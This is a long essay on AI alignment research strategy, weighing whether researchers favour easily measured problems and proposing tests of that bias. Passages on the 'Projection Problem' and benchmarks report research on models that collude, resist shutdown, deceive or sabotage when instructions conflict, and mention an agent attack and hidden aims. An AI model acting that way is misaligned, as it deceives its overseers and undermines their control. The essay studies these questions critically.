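Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf. In the long run they hope for a theory of "ecosystem alignment", which would explain how a whole society of people and machines could keep serving human interests. Economists, historians and anthropologists would be as useful for this as computer scientists.

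They say that fears of misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, and that methods for making a single system do what its designers intend are "not sufficient". They also complain that most benchmarks cover easily scored tasks in science and mathematics, and ask for tests of whether AI can move people emotionally or invent an ideology.

Kulveit and colleagues' own proposals could attract the same complaint. A statistician could measure AI's share of national income, but that wouldn't show how much influence people still had. If workers' share fell, people might keep plenty of influence if they owned the machines and voted on how to use them, or almost none if they did not. Kulveit and colleagues concede that they have no outside standard for judging how well many of these systems serve people, and that nobody yet knows how to distinguish AI that helps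 people from AI that displaces them. If funders paid only for the statistics, researchers might again concentrate on what is easy to measure and neglect these harder questions.

Christiano described a related danger in 2019, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He warned that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. A company can count clicks more easily than it can tell whether its customers' lives have improved, and a powerful AI that pursued clicks would widen the gap between clicks and benefit to customers. On this account, the preference for measurable things is itself the danger, and it also distorts research on that danger.

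### Tests of superintelligence on chatbots

People can also share a threat model and disagree about whether an experiment is relevant to it. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that superintelligent AI is the right starting point for safety research, but argues that two things go wrong when researchers turn this fear into experiments on today's language models. The essay calls this the Projection Problem.

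According to the essay, one mistake is to treat a chatbot as a small superintelligence. Researchers fear future systems that collude, protect themselves from shutdown or carry out deceptive plans over months, so they test current models for signs of these behaviors. The author thinks current models lack the prerequisites, since they can't stay consistent when someone slightly rewords a prompt. When a model faces two conflicting instructions, it reasons its way to one of them, and researchers then report that it chose to deceive. The author thinks this shows only that the model can reason and that its training was brittle. Chatbots also write about the oneness of all things, but nobody treats that as evidence that future AI will be deeply spiritual.

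The essay therefore separates a *misaligned AI*, which has aims of its own, from a *failure to align*, in which developers trained a system and it did not do what they wanted. This distinction helps in interpreting an experiment, but less in deciding how much to worry. If a model reasons its way into sabotage whenever its instructions conflict, and instructions often conflict in real use, the damage will be the same whether or not the model had aims of its own. The claim about prerequisites is also becoming harder to defend, because the Hugging Face attack took more consistency than the essay attributes to current models. The attack does not by itself show that OpenAI's agents had hidden aims.

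The other mistake comes from a series of steps that each look reasonable: superintelligence is the greatest danger, so alignment matters most, so researchers should align current models to learn how to align later ones. They end up testing and monitoring commercial products, which companies would pay for anyway. The author compares this with charities that fear rogue self-driving cars and pay researchers to make today's cars safer. That work would be valuable, but it would put self-driving cars on the road sooner.

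Only part of this criticism is a streetlight accusation. The complaint about deception experiments is mostly that they don't answer the question they were designed to answer, which better experiments could fix. The complaint about product safety repeats Wentworth's point that companies will do visible work themselves, and adds that such work speeds up AI development.

### Dai's argument about visible problems

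Wei Dai gives that last point its most general form. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he says he had felt inexplicably bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often asked for more philosophers to work on it. He traced the feeling to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI, or to allow its deployment, while they can see that a serious safety problem is unsolved.
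2. Solving a legible problem, one they can see and understand, therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Other problems that threaten human survival are illegible, so leaders may well deploy the AI while these are unsolved.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. So work on highly legible problems does little good or even harm, much as work on making AI more capable does, while work on illegible problems avoids this drawback.

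Dai adds that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. His examples of highly legible problems include chatbots that help terrorists build biological weapons or that openly express a wish to exterminate humanity. He suggests that the most legible problem at Elon Musk's company xAI is probably "wokeness".

He gave no illegible examples in the original post because most readers would not understand them or would deny that they were real problems. After many requests, he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. AI might give people power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and that power might corrupt them. AI might also manipulate people, whether or not anyone intended it to. People might also use a well-aligned AI to enforce moral beliefs that grew out of competition for status. Someone who shares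 these fears could regard even excellent research on obedience as a streetlight, since an obedient AI would also serve corrupted owners.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. The commenter who cited the Pentagon's contract with xAI used it to question what they called "the halt assumption". One contract is weak evidence, because it was a customer's decision about an embarrassing fault, and leaders might respond differently to a deadly one. Another commenter expected competition to push leaders into deploying the system even if someone showed them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A third pointed out that software companies have rushed out products ever since they could repair them over the internet, and thought chatbot developers would do the same.

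Dai's examples offer the premise some support, but only for faults that a company can fix fairly quickly. They don't show that a company would wait years for a fix. Dai replied that anyone with such doubts could replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". This saves the argument but narrows it, because if few problems would hold up a release, most work on visible problems does no harm of the kind Dai describes.

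Extra work on a visible safety problem can do harm on balance even if leaders probably won't wait for that problem to be solved before they deploy. Suppose (with invented numbers) that safety requires solving one visible problem and one hidden one. If leaders wait until the visible problem is solved, extra work on it shortens the wait, and the chance of solving the hidden problem in time falls from 30 to 20 percent. If leaders won't wait, they deploy on a fixed date, by which the hidden problem has a 10 percent chance of being solved. Extra work then raises the chance of solving the visible problem from 50 to 70 percent, and the chance of solving both from 5 to 7 percent. The work lowers the chance of safety by ten percentage points in the first case and raises it by two in the second, so it does harm on balance if the chance that leaders wait is more than one in six.

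Now suppose each solution would remove half the risk by itself. The extra work then removes 5 percentage points less of the risk if leaders wait and 10 points more if they don't, so it does harm only if they are more than two-thirds likely to wait. Doubts about the halt assumption therefore matter much more to people who value partial solutions than to those who think safety is all or nothing.

One commenter said Dai's post was close to their own thinking but disliked its argument about timing. They were suspicious of any argument for avoiding something good because others will respond badly. The reply was that a more capable AI also does harm only if someone deploys it too soon or fails to secure it, yet many people in the field oppose making AI more capable. The commenter was more worried that people often make illegible problems worse while solving legible ones, and gave RLHF as the main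 example.

### Which problems leaders will see in time

Dai also restates, in his own terms, Christiano's counterargument that solving an obscure problem may first require solving a more visible one. People may need to learn to align current models before they can solve scalable alignment, which means keeping AI systems aligned as they become much more capable. If so, someone could accept Dai's whole argument and still work on RLHF to build the knowledge and skills that the harder problem requires.

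Dai would question how strong this dependence is and how promising the existing approaches to scalable alignment are. He would also ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on than scalable alignment. The counterargument justifies only as much work on RLHF as the next step needs, so it would not support a researcher who kept improving chatbots' behavior long after learning what they could from that work.

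Another commenter on Dai's post thought that many safety researchers already accepted his principle, because it resembles the familiar advice to do work that wouldn't otherwise get done. The commenter cited a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, imagines a company that is about to deploy a transformative AI and is handling alignment as sensibly as it can. He asks what research he could do now to improve the company's plan. The commenter suggested that, in Dai's terms, Shlegeris is looking for problems that companies can't see yet but will see by the time it matters.

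On this reading, Dai and the researchers he criticises disagree about two questions of fact: which problems leaders can see today, and which they will come to see before they deploy transformative AI. Dai thinks most work on aligning current kinds of AI addresses problems leaders already see, while many who do the work think executives and policymakers are still unaware of many of these problems. Many researchers also expect failures to become obvious as AI improves, as some did after the release of ChatGPT and reports of psychosis among chatbot users, so they think the best plan is to have solutions ready. Dai doubts that leaders will ever notice some of the philosophical problems on their own, so he puts more effort into explaining them.

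The commenter's own views were closer to Dai's, for a further reason. People who work on aligning today's kind of model because they think AGI will probably be built that way may help bring that about.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether gradual disempowerment is legible. One called it an illegible problem that would remain after people solved alignment. Another replied that it was obvious to some readers of Kulveit and colleagues, while others thought it would not be an issue if people solved alignment. Whether a problem is legible therefore varies from one safety researcher to another.

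### Which areas each view would call a streetlight

In the table below, "yes" means that someone with the view in that row would say the area gets more effort than it deserves because its results or arguments come easily. "No" means that they either value the area or consider it unimportant for some other reason. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from the threat model. The other entries follow from what the people named have said.

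| View of the main danger | Teaching chatbots to refuse harmful requests | Testing current models for scheming | Aligning superintelligence | Investigating present harms | Measuring human influence over society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: failures that stay hidden | Yes | Yes* | No | Yes* | No* |
| Christiano: loss of control, with failures that show up early | No | No | No | Unclear | No* |
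| Loi and colleagues: present harms and unaccountable power | No* | Yes* | Yes | No | No* |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: misuse and systemic harm from a normal technology | Yes* | No | No* | No | No* |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual loss of human influence | Yes* | Yes* | No* | No* | No |
| Dai: problems that leaders cannot see | Yes* | No* | No* | Unclear | No* |

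## How measurability distorts a field, and why explaining a choice does not refute it

Wentworth, Dai, and Loi and colleagues disagree about where the danger lies, but they all think that many capable people are working on the wrong thing. People who believe this usually explain it by pointing to careers, money, habit or fear. These are often plausible explanations of how a measurability bias could arise, but they do not show that the people they describe are wrong about AI risk.

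### Alice, Bob and Carol

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explains the bias with stories about invented newcomers. Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university, and each gets a place on a training programme or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but gives up after a few months and moves to the technical side of AI governance. Bob spends those months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

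A field can shift toward easy problems without anyone acting foolishly. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year half of those working on hard problems leave the field, as do a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones, although the newcomers had no preference for easy work.

The ratio would be the same if the hard problems were unimportant, or if they were impossible, in which case people would be right to leave. Sciences abandon dead ends in much the same way. But after a few months, Alice would have equally little to show for a problem that will take ten years and one that nobody will ever solve, so the two look the same.

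Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers drift toward easy work. His example is Carol, who reaches the core problem of ELK, which is how to manage without trustworthy sensors. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

She justifies her work afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that her work is only for near-term AI, which she hopes will solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that she usually never asks whether her work helps align superintelligence, because the people around her act as though it is useful.

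Wentworth offers little evidence for the flinch beyond his own impressions of people in the field. He does mention a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which participants tried to work out whole levels before making a move. Apparently they very reliably added false assumptions and said the levels were impossible without them. But a player who calls a level impossible is wrong because the designer made sure it has a solution, and nobody has made sure that ELK has one.

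Carol's justifications are also hard to tell apart from good reasons. Christiano thinks that checking research is much easier than producing it, which would make it sensible to rely on near-term AI to help with the harder problems. Someone who gives the same justification as Carol may have flinched, or may have thought about it as carefully as Christiano has. Wentworth warns that a person who has flinched will respond to a refuted justification by finding another, but a person who has several good reasons will do the same.

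### Whether anyone flinches

One commenter on Wentworth's post asked whether the flinch actually happens. They agreed that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, but saw no sign of flinching or dishonesty. They added that researchers win respect for describing new difficulties such as sensor tampering, which would give Carol a reason to stay with hers. Another commenter replied that the flinch absolutely happens, and that five years earlier people had been more honest about it, saying more or less that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends.

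That reply better supports a different explanation. People who say openly that they need an income have made a deliberate career decision, whereas Carol turns away by reflex without realising it.

The sceptical commenter also raised a harder problem for Wentworth. A flinch might explain why nobody can convince Carol that her own project is useless, but not why her colleagues, who have no stake in it, aren't convinced either. A defender of the flinch explanation answered that such distortions spread, because someone who protects a favourite plan by ruling out vastly superhuman AI will then miss the flaws in other plans, such as releasing AI in stages and recalling it if it behaves badly. This may sometimes happen, but the same answer could explain any failure to persuade people, including one caused by a bad argument.

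A third participant had found that researchers often accept that their approach can't solve alignment, but say it is still valuable as one part of a larger solution or as a step toward something better. The defender of the flinch partly agreed, and thought that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by collective streetlighting, but much too slowly. By this point the two sides were disagreeing about how much time is left and how strange advanced minds will be, and studying Carol can't settle either question.

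Another commenter thought the usual failure was simpler: most people never think hard about what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. This commenter had met extremely clever people who could probably make progress on hard problems but had picked interesting ones that wouldn't help. They also blamed AI companies, because engineering-heavy projects attract good engineers, who favour problems they can make immediate progress on. If this commenter is right, Wentworth's plan to recruit people with the ability of a postdoctoral physicist could bring in more clever people who choose their problems badly.

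### Rewarding only the measured task

Economists have studied how measurability can distort people's work even when nobody flinches from hard problems or leaves the field. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

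A simplified version needs only a few lines. A researcher has 40 hours a week and spends t₁ of them on measured work and t₂ on unmeasured work. She values both kinds for their own sake, but tires of each, so that the last hour she spends on either is worth 40 minus the number of hours she has already spent on it. A funder then adds a reward r for each hour of measured work. She will move hours from one task to the other until the last hour of each is worth the same to her:

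r + (40 − t₁) = 40 − t₂

This means that t₁ − t₂ = r. Since the hours add up to 40,

t₁ = 20 + r/2 and t₂ = 20 − r/2

With no reward, she splits her week evenly between measured and unmeasured work. With a reward of 20, she does 30 hours of measured work and 10 of unmeasured work, and with a reward of 40 she stops doing unmeasured work. She still enjoys it as much as before, but she could now earn a reward by spending those hours on measured work instead. If the two tasks didn't compete for time, she could respond to the reward by working extra hours in the evenings, without cutting back on unmeasured work.

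As with Alice and Bob, none of this depends on which kind of work is more valuable. The reward pushes the researcher away from her earlier work whether that work was crucial to alignment or a hopeless theory.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output are available. A fixed wage sets r to zero, which protects the unmeasured task as long as the worker has some other reason to do it. The risk for a funder of alignment research is paying people who do nothing. One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that any large funder could tell who is really trying to solve the problem. A funder also cannot remove every reward, because Bob is motivated partly by the feeling that he is making progress, which he would still have on a fixed salary.

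Another of their remedies is to put easily measured tasks and harder-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that strong rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second. Wentworth proposes something similar for different reasons. He wants a group of physicists to work on alignment in a community mostly separate from the existing field, where others would notice and encourage progress on the hard problems.

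### Arguments that suit the people who make them

Companies can also favour convenient views about AI risk. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company, called Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI. Sam needs a safety strategy, either for show or because he is sincerely worried but prone to rationalising. He consults two clever people called Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and can't be combined with racing. Paul's view, read loosely, implies that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favourable to racing than anything Paul believes.

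In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a similar history of real companies. He describes a movement he calls *pragmatic alignment*, whose members justified their projects by predicting how they would affect the arrival of AGI. They accepted such predictions from one another and almost never objected when somebody misused them. Ngo thinks these arguments are dangerously flexible, because the future could unfold in so many ways that someone who wants to do a project can usually find a future in which it helps. Other researchers might have pointed this out, but they were afraid to criticise the powerful and tended to assume that everyone meant well.

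Ngo gives examples of projects that people described as alignment research but that made AI more capable. Around 2021, a team at OpenAI built WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. As he remembers it, the argument that models would be more honest if they could look things up was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, people argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, and then used reinforcement learning to improve their language models. Anthropic's first paper described its work on a general-purpose assistant as tackling alignment directly, although the company was creating the assistant in order to have something to align.

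Ngo is especially critical of arguments about *overhangs*. If computer chips accumulate while the methods for using them lag behind, a new method could suddenly make AI much more capable by using all the chips at once. Some people therefore argued that improving the methods early was safer. According to Ngo, they used this kind of argument for whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would hold AI back later. Eventually people had found reasons to speed up methods, investment and public understanding, which left very little to hold AI back.

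Ngo remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, making this argument for faster progress on methods. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. A conflict between someone's argument and their plans is better evidence of a hidden motive than the fact that the argument suits them, though people can change their minds. The evidence is weaker when different people's arguments together leave nothing to slow AI down, because one person may consistently want faster methods while another consistently wants more investment.

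Ngo includes himself, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also discovered that he had once downvoted a critical post. He thinks he did so because he feared it would turn OpenAI against the alignment community. These admissions are convincing evidence about Ngo but weaker evidence about his colleagues, because he expects that most of them cared less about prestige than he did.

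A reader of Ngo's series suggested that making AI more capable was easier than aligning it, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race toward it. This explanation involves much less self-deception, since the same history could have happened even if everyone had reasoned well. Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. His complaint is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they set out to do can't be trusted with great power.

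The attraction in most of this was importance or money more than quick results, so strictly speaking it is not measurability bias. RLHF comes closer. Researchers had justified it as a first step toward supervising AI on work that people can't judge for themselves, but Ngo says the next step more or less never came. By then RLHF had improved products that millions of people used, and a theory of supervision with nothing to demonstrate could plausibly have lost out to it.

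### When an explanation undermines a belief

Suppose someone tells Bob that he believes in debate only because it is convenient. Written out, the argument might be:

1. You believe that A is important because A is convenient to work on.
2. Whether A is convenient has no bearing on whether it is important.
3. So you would probably believe that A is important even if it were not.
4. So your belief is unreliable, and you should not trust it.

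Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. Even if every step is right, it doesn't show that A is unimportant. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of a room's temperature, but the room may still be at 20 degrees.

Roger White examines such arguments in his 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…* He begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief but is also a good reason for it, so pointing to the memory does not undermine the belief. Convenience can be a reason too. If Bob is deciding how to spend the next year, it matters that he is getting results, because that bears on tractability. His results are irrelevant only to his separate belief that debate addresses a large share of the risk.

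White doubts that the cause of a belief does much by itself to undermine it. He discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements that depend on the facts. Those who trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen had studied at Oxford, and he worried that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. White suggests that much of this worry comes from disagreement, since equally able people heard similar arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Similarly, a researcher who runs experiments at an AI company might have become a theorist if she had started at MIRI. If that bothers her, it may be mainly because intelligent people at MIRI disagree with her, and she already knew that they did.

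Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning that something irrelevant influenced your belief should lower your confidence to the extent that it gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. The reason has to be independent of the belief in question and the reasoning behind it. She rejects the stronger demand that you find independent reason to think you are right, because people could not meet it for many of their most basic beliefs and would have to give up almost everything they believe.

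A critic could meet Vavova's test by showing that researchers whose income depends on quick results have often overrated their topics, using past cases where the topics' importance is now well known. *The Field of AI Alignment* offers no such evidence. Wentworth's story says that Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck, but Bob would dispute that claim, and Wentworth himself qualifies it with "(I would say)". So it gives Bob no independent evidence that he is wrong. The story does give a plausible account of how he could go wrong, which is a reason to look for evidence that he has.

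A funder may still want to know how much weight to give Bob's opinion. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that debate is important, then hears Bob say it is. If researchers like Bob say this 90 percent of the time when debate is important and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, the funder's estimate should rise to 0.45/0.60, or 75 percent. If their careers lead them to say it 90 percent of the time whether or not it is important, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. A successful debunking argument would therefore bring the funder's estimate from 75 percent back to 50, but the funder would need evidence about debate itself to go lower.

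Debunking also doesn't weaken Bob's arguments and experiments, as long as the funder can check them without relying on his word. In the story about Sam, he would have adopted Paul's view whether or not it was true, so his endorsement is worthless as evidence, but the story gives no reason to doubt how Paul arrived at the view. Ngo describes a real case of the opposite mistake, in which people treated Christiano's correct prediction that AI would improve gradually as evidence in favour of the strategy of OpenAI, where he worked.

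### Explaining the error before finding it

C. S. Lewis coined a name for the abuse of such explanations in his 1940s essay *Bulverism*. He imagines five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hearing his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that they are wrong and explain how they became so silly.

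Lewis gives a better example for a dispute about research, in which he has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can't find out by examining his state of mind, and has to check the sum. If the sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask whether wishful thinking caused the error. Lewis objects to explaining an error before showing that there is one.

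Ngo gets the order right at least once, citing evidence before he turns to motives. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without RLHF if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He takes the larger model to have learned from example answers. Christiano could dispute what this result shows about ChatGPT, and their dispute would then be about language models.

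Wentworth is a harder case, since he openly leaves it to other posts to argue that most of the field is streetlighting. This is not quite Bulverism, because he has made the argument elsewhere, or thinks that he and Soares have. A reader unconvinced by those posts will learn from this one how people might come to make such a mistake, but will get no new reason to think they have made it.

### The same treatment for theorists

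People who dislike foundational research can explain why others do it just as easily. The commenter who called it a castle in the clouds thought that arguments from game theory had first persuaded many researchers to take AI risk seriously. Those researchers have a motive to keep believing the arguments (the sunk cost fallacy), because otherwise they might conclude that they had wasted years of work. The commenter also admitted to staying with theory too long because it was fun.

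One early contributor to agent foundations supports part of this account. They wrote that the field has little connection to aligning the AI systems companies are now developing, and described it as only an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. They said they loved doing it and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

An opponent could explain Wentworth's view in the same way. According to one reviewer of his post, he likes research that resembles physics, and his remedy for the field's problems is to recruit physicists. His taste may have biased that recommendation, but someone could also make it because physicists really were the right people for the job.

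Explanations like these do not refute the beliefs they explain. If they did, it would be false that the next researcher should work on theory rather than experiments, and also false that they should work on experiments rather than theory. Unless the two are equally good uses of a researcher, one of those beliefs is true. Lewis made the same point against followers of Freud and Marx, who explained their opponents' ideas by hidden wishes or social class. If such causes discredit every idea, they discredit Freud's and Marx's ideas too. If they discredit only some ideas, people need another way to find out which.

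One side's explanation could still be much better than the other's. Experimental research offers more jobs, so someone might argue that people have a stronger incentive to choose it. But people can choose correctly even under a strong incentive, and it matters whether they would have noticed if they had chosen wrongly. It is also unclear which influences are irrelevant. Another reviewer of Wentworth's post, who found his account of flinching insightful, thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity if they have developed good taste in research. If so, a theorist's enjoyment may be partly a response to something real, like an experienced doctor's hunch about a patient, and pointing out that the work is fun would do little to discredit the choice.

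### Why the causes still matter

A third reviewer complained about "armchair psychologizing" and said their least favourite kind of post on the forum was speculation about which mental defects make one's opponents disagree. They also found Wentworth's proposal to recruit smarter people neither interesting nor insightful. The complaint about psychologizing is fair to the extent that Wentworth guesses at what goes on in people's heads without much evidence.

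But Wentworth says that the researchers he describes are not his intended audience. The best reply to the reviewer is that outsiders often have to decide whom to believe, and the causes of error matter to them. The first hundred people in the invented field split evenly between easy and hard problems, but a newcomer who surveyed it after three years would find about six people on easy problems for every one on hard problems, and might mistake that ratio for expert judgment. The newcomer should give the majority's view less weight, but this is not a reason to join the minority.

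A funder has more to gain from knowing the cause, because different causes call for different remedies. If the field loses people like Alice, the funder could offer longer grants, or pay her to write down why she couldn't solve ELK so that the next person starts further along. Longer grants wouldn't help Carol, who gave up within seconds, but she might benefit from working with someone who sees how to approach the problem. If people never ask whether their work would help, the funder could ask applicants to explain how it would before giving them money. If companies promote the views that suit them, researchers with other employers will have to keep developing other views.

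A funder can afford to try these remedies without fully understanding anyone's motives, but some of them would waste money if the funder had the cause wrong. If Alice's problem is impossible, for example, giving her ten years to work on it would be worse than letting her leave.

Ngo thinks people who make complicated strategic decisions should state their cruxes and acknowledge when events disprove them, a habit that would help with several of these causes. For example, people who wanted to speed up AI to avoid an overhang often assumed that the supply of chips would be hard to increase. They could have said in advance how much investment in AI would prove them wrong. Ngo cites a figure that such investment accounted for 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Anyone who had named a lower figure would now have to reconsider, whether they had been honest, careless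 or fooling themselves.

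## Tests that separate measurability bias from disagreement about importance

Staff counts alone can't show whether researchers in a field choose problems because they are easy to measure or because they think those problems matter most. But the two kinds of field should behave differently when researchers state their own fears, when a new benchmark appears, or when an old one turns out to be worthless. The five tests below look for such differences, though each can make honest researchers look biased or biased ones look honest.

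### Does the work fit the researcher's own threat model?

The simplest test is to ask researchers which AI risks they fear and how tractable they think work on those risks is, and then check whether their work fits their answers. This doesn't require deciding who is right about AI risk.

Suppose 100 researchers all say there is a 40 percent chance that the danger from AI will show up early and a 60 percent chance that it will stay hidden. They also say that work on the two dangers is equally tractable. In the square-root model of the field, this means p = 0.4 and a = b, so the best ratio of measurable to hard-to-measure work is

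x/y = (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 0.44

That puts about 31 people on measurable work and 69 on the rest. If 90 are doing measurable work, the extra 59 need an explanation. By the researchers' own estimates, their work would then be achieving only 79 percent of what it could.

A measurability bias would explain the 59, but so would several innocent facts:

- They may think measurable work is more tractable than they first said. If it is twice as tractable, the model puts 64 people on it, which leaves 26 to explain. If it is 4.5 times as tractable, the model puts 90 people on it and leaves none.
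- Measurable work may also help with hidden dangers. If each person doing it contributes a quarter as much against a hidden danger as a specialist would, the best number is about 50. If each contributes half as much, it is 94.
- Only ten of them may have the skills for theory.
- Some may be doing experiments for a year or two as training.
- They may have found nobody to supervise anything else. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field is good at bringing in young researchers but short of senior ones to mentor them.
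- Their managers may have chosen for them. This is a weaker excuse at OpenAI if Sam Altman is right that researchers there work on whatever they are going to work on, a remark that Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) quotes.

Some of these explanations are easy to check. People who say they are training can give a date when they expect to move, and someone can check two years later whether they did. A researcher who took the only job on offer isn't biased, although whoever decided which jobs to fund might be.

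Comparing researchers with different views is more informative than studying one group. If people choose sincerely and think the two kinds of work are equally tractable, about 6 in 100 of those with p = 0.2 should be doing measurable work, compared with about 90 in 100 of those with p = 0.75. If they choose only by how quickly the work produces results, the same large majority of both groups will be doing measurable work. Shortages of skills, jobs and supervisors could push both groups toward measurable work, but would not by themselves explain equal shares in the two groups.

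A biased researcher can pass this test by changing their beliefs to suit their work. Bob, who stayed with debate because he was getting results, might now sincerely say that debate addresses most of the risk. Asking people before they choose a topic, for instance when they apply to a training programme, would be better. Honest researchers can also fail because they are vague about probabilities. Someone who says 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Friday has moved the ideal number from 31 to 69 without changing their mind about anything in particular.

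Published reviews don't yet contain the data needed for this test, which depends on what the researchers themselves believe. Arb Research's review gives some lines of work a "target case", which indicates how pessimistic a situation the work is meant for. It labels unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as work for a pessimistic case. But according to the review's *Methodology* page, such labels are its compilers' best guesses.

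### Does effort follow a new benchmark?

A participant in one forum argument about interpretability pointed out that people can build streetlights. Suppose a group builds one by publishing the first good benchmark for detecting hidden aims, and nobody's view of how dangerous hidden aims are changes. If researchers had avoided the topic because they had no way to measure it, many will now start working on it. Those who had sincerely judged it unimportant should keep working on other things, because a new way to measure something does not make it more important.

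A benchmark can also make a problem more tractable by letting researchers find out which of their ideas work, which gives even an unbiased researcher a reason to move to that problem. In the model, a field with p = 0.5 and a = b should split 50/50. If a benchmark then doubles the tractability of work on the hidden danger, the best split becomes 20/80. Thirty people in every hundred should change topics, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

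What the new arrivals do therefore matters. Those who came because the problem had become more tractable should be willing to work on important parts of it that the benchmark doesn't score, while those who came for the scores will mostly try to raise them. The test can be run again once the best systems score close to 100 percent, because people who came for the scores will tend to leave then, even if hidden aims are as dangerous as ever.

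The first results can also change people's estimates of the risk. If the benchmark finds hidden aims in half of all models, it is sensible for people to move to the topic. Someone running this test would have to record people's estimates before the results, ask for them again afterward, and exclude anyone who had become more worried.

The recent growth in evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, has more than one possible explanation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people at AI safety organisations, lists 100 people under evaluations, all at three organisations that started in 2023: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. A critic could attribute this growth to a preference for measurable work. It may also reflect changed estimates of the risk, because ChatGPT had come out shortly before and many people were becoming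 more worried about AI.

Arb Research's annual reviews might show smaller shifts, but their categories change from year to year. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, partly because the compilers looked harder.

### Is there a path from the easy problem to the hard one?

Researchers often defend work on an easier problem as a step toward a harder one. A sincere defender should be able to describe the remaining steps and name a result that would show the plan had failed, and should change course if that result arrives. Someone avoiding the hard problem is more likely to have a vague plan and keep postponing the hard part.

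This question was central to the forum argument about interpretability. A critic listed problems they thought the research was avoiding, such as how to follow a mind whose new ideas reorganise its old ones. A defender replied that the field was moving toward these problems, for instance by studying how models change during training. The critic asked whether any results so far came near the core difficulties of alignment. To the critic, researchers seemed to be admitting that the problems were real and promising to think about them later. The critic found this understandable but still considered it streetlighting.

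The critic then made the case for postponement more fully than the defender had. Work on simpler things builds knowledge, skills and tools. It also finds ordinary explanations for odd behaviour, so that it doesn't distract people when they reach the harder problems. The critic thought this was probably true to some extent, but wanted to distinguish work that addresses a problem now from work that might address it someday. They also thought people had to consider now what kind of approach could ever succeed. The defender knew of no clear progress on the critic's problems yet, but had been making a claim about the field's direction and was willing to argue about its speed.

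Postponement alone is weak evidence of streetlighting, because anyone who works in a sensible order postpones some things. It matters more whether the early work helps with the postponed problems. The critic predicted that if researchers applied interpretability to real minds (which the critic does not think language models are), they would get some easy results and then their methods would stop working. Later methods would look more and more like reflection on one's own thinking, and even these would fail once the mind being studied began to invent concepts that no human had.

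A third participant asked for something testable and suggested an experiment on whether a model trained on two styles of computer code could still explain one style after further training on the other. The critic thought this missed the point and proposed a different study, in which an AI system that doesn't explicitly understand probability learns to play gambling games. A researcher who can see only part of the system's internals has to notice that it is starting to reason as probability theory recommends, before it does so explicitly. The third participant was interested but thought the project was probably too big for a pilot.

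An interpretability team could adopt this as a milestone. Repeated failure would be evidence that interpretability work doesn't lead to progress on the critic's problems, at least with the team's methods. Success would be weaker evidence that it does, because the critic called this an easy version of the task. The researcher already understands probability, but a superintelligence might have ideas that no researcher understands.

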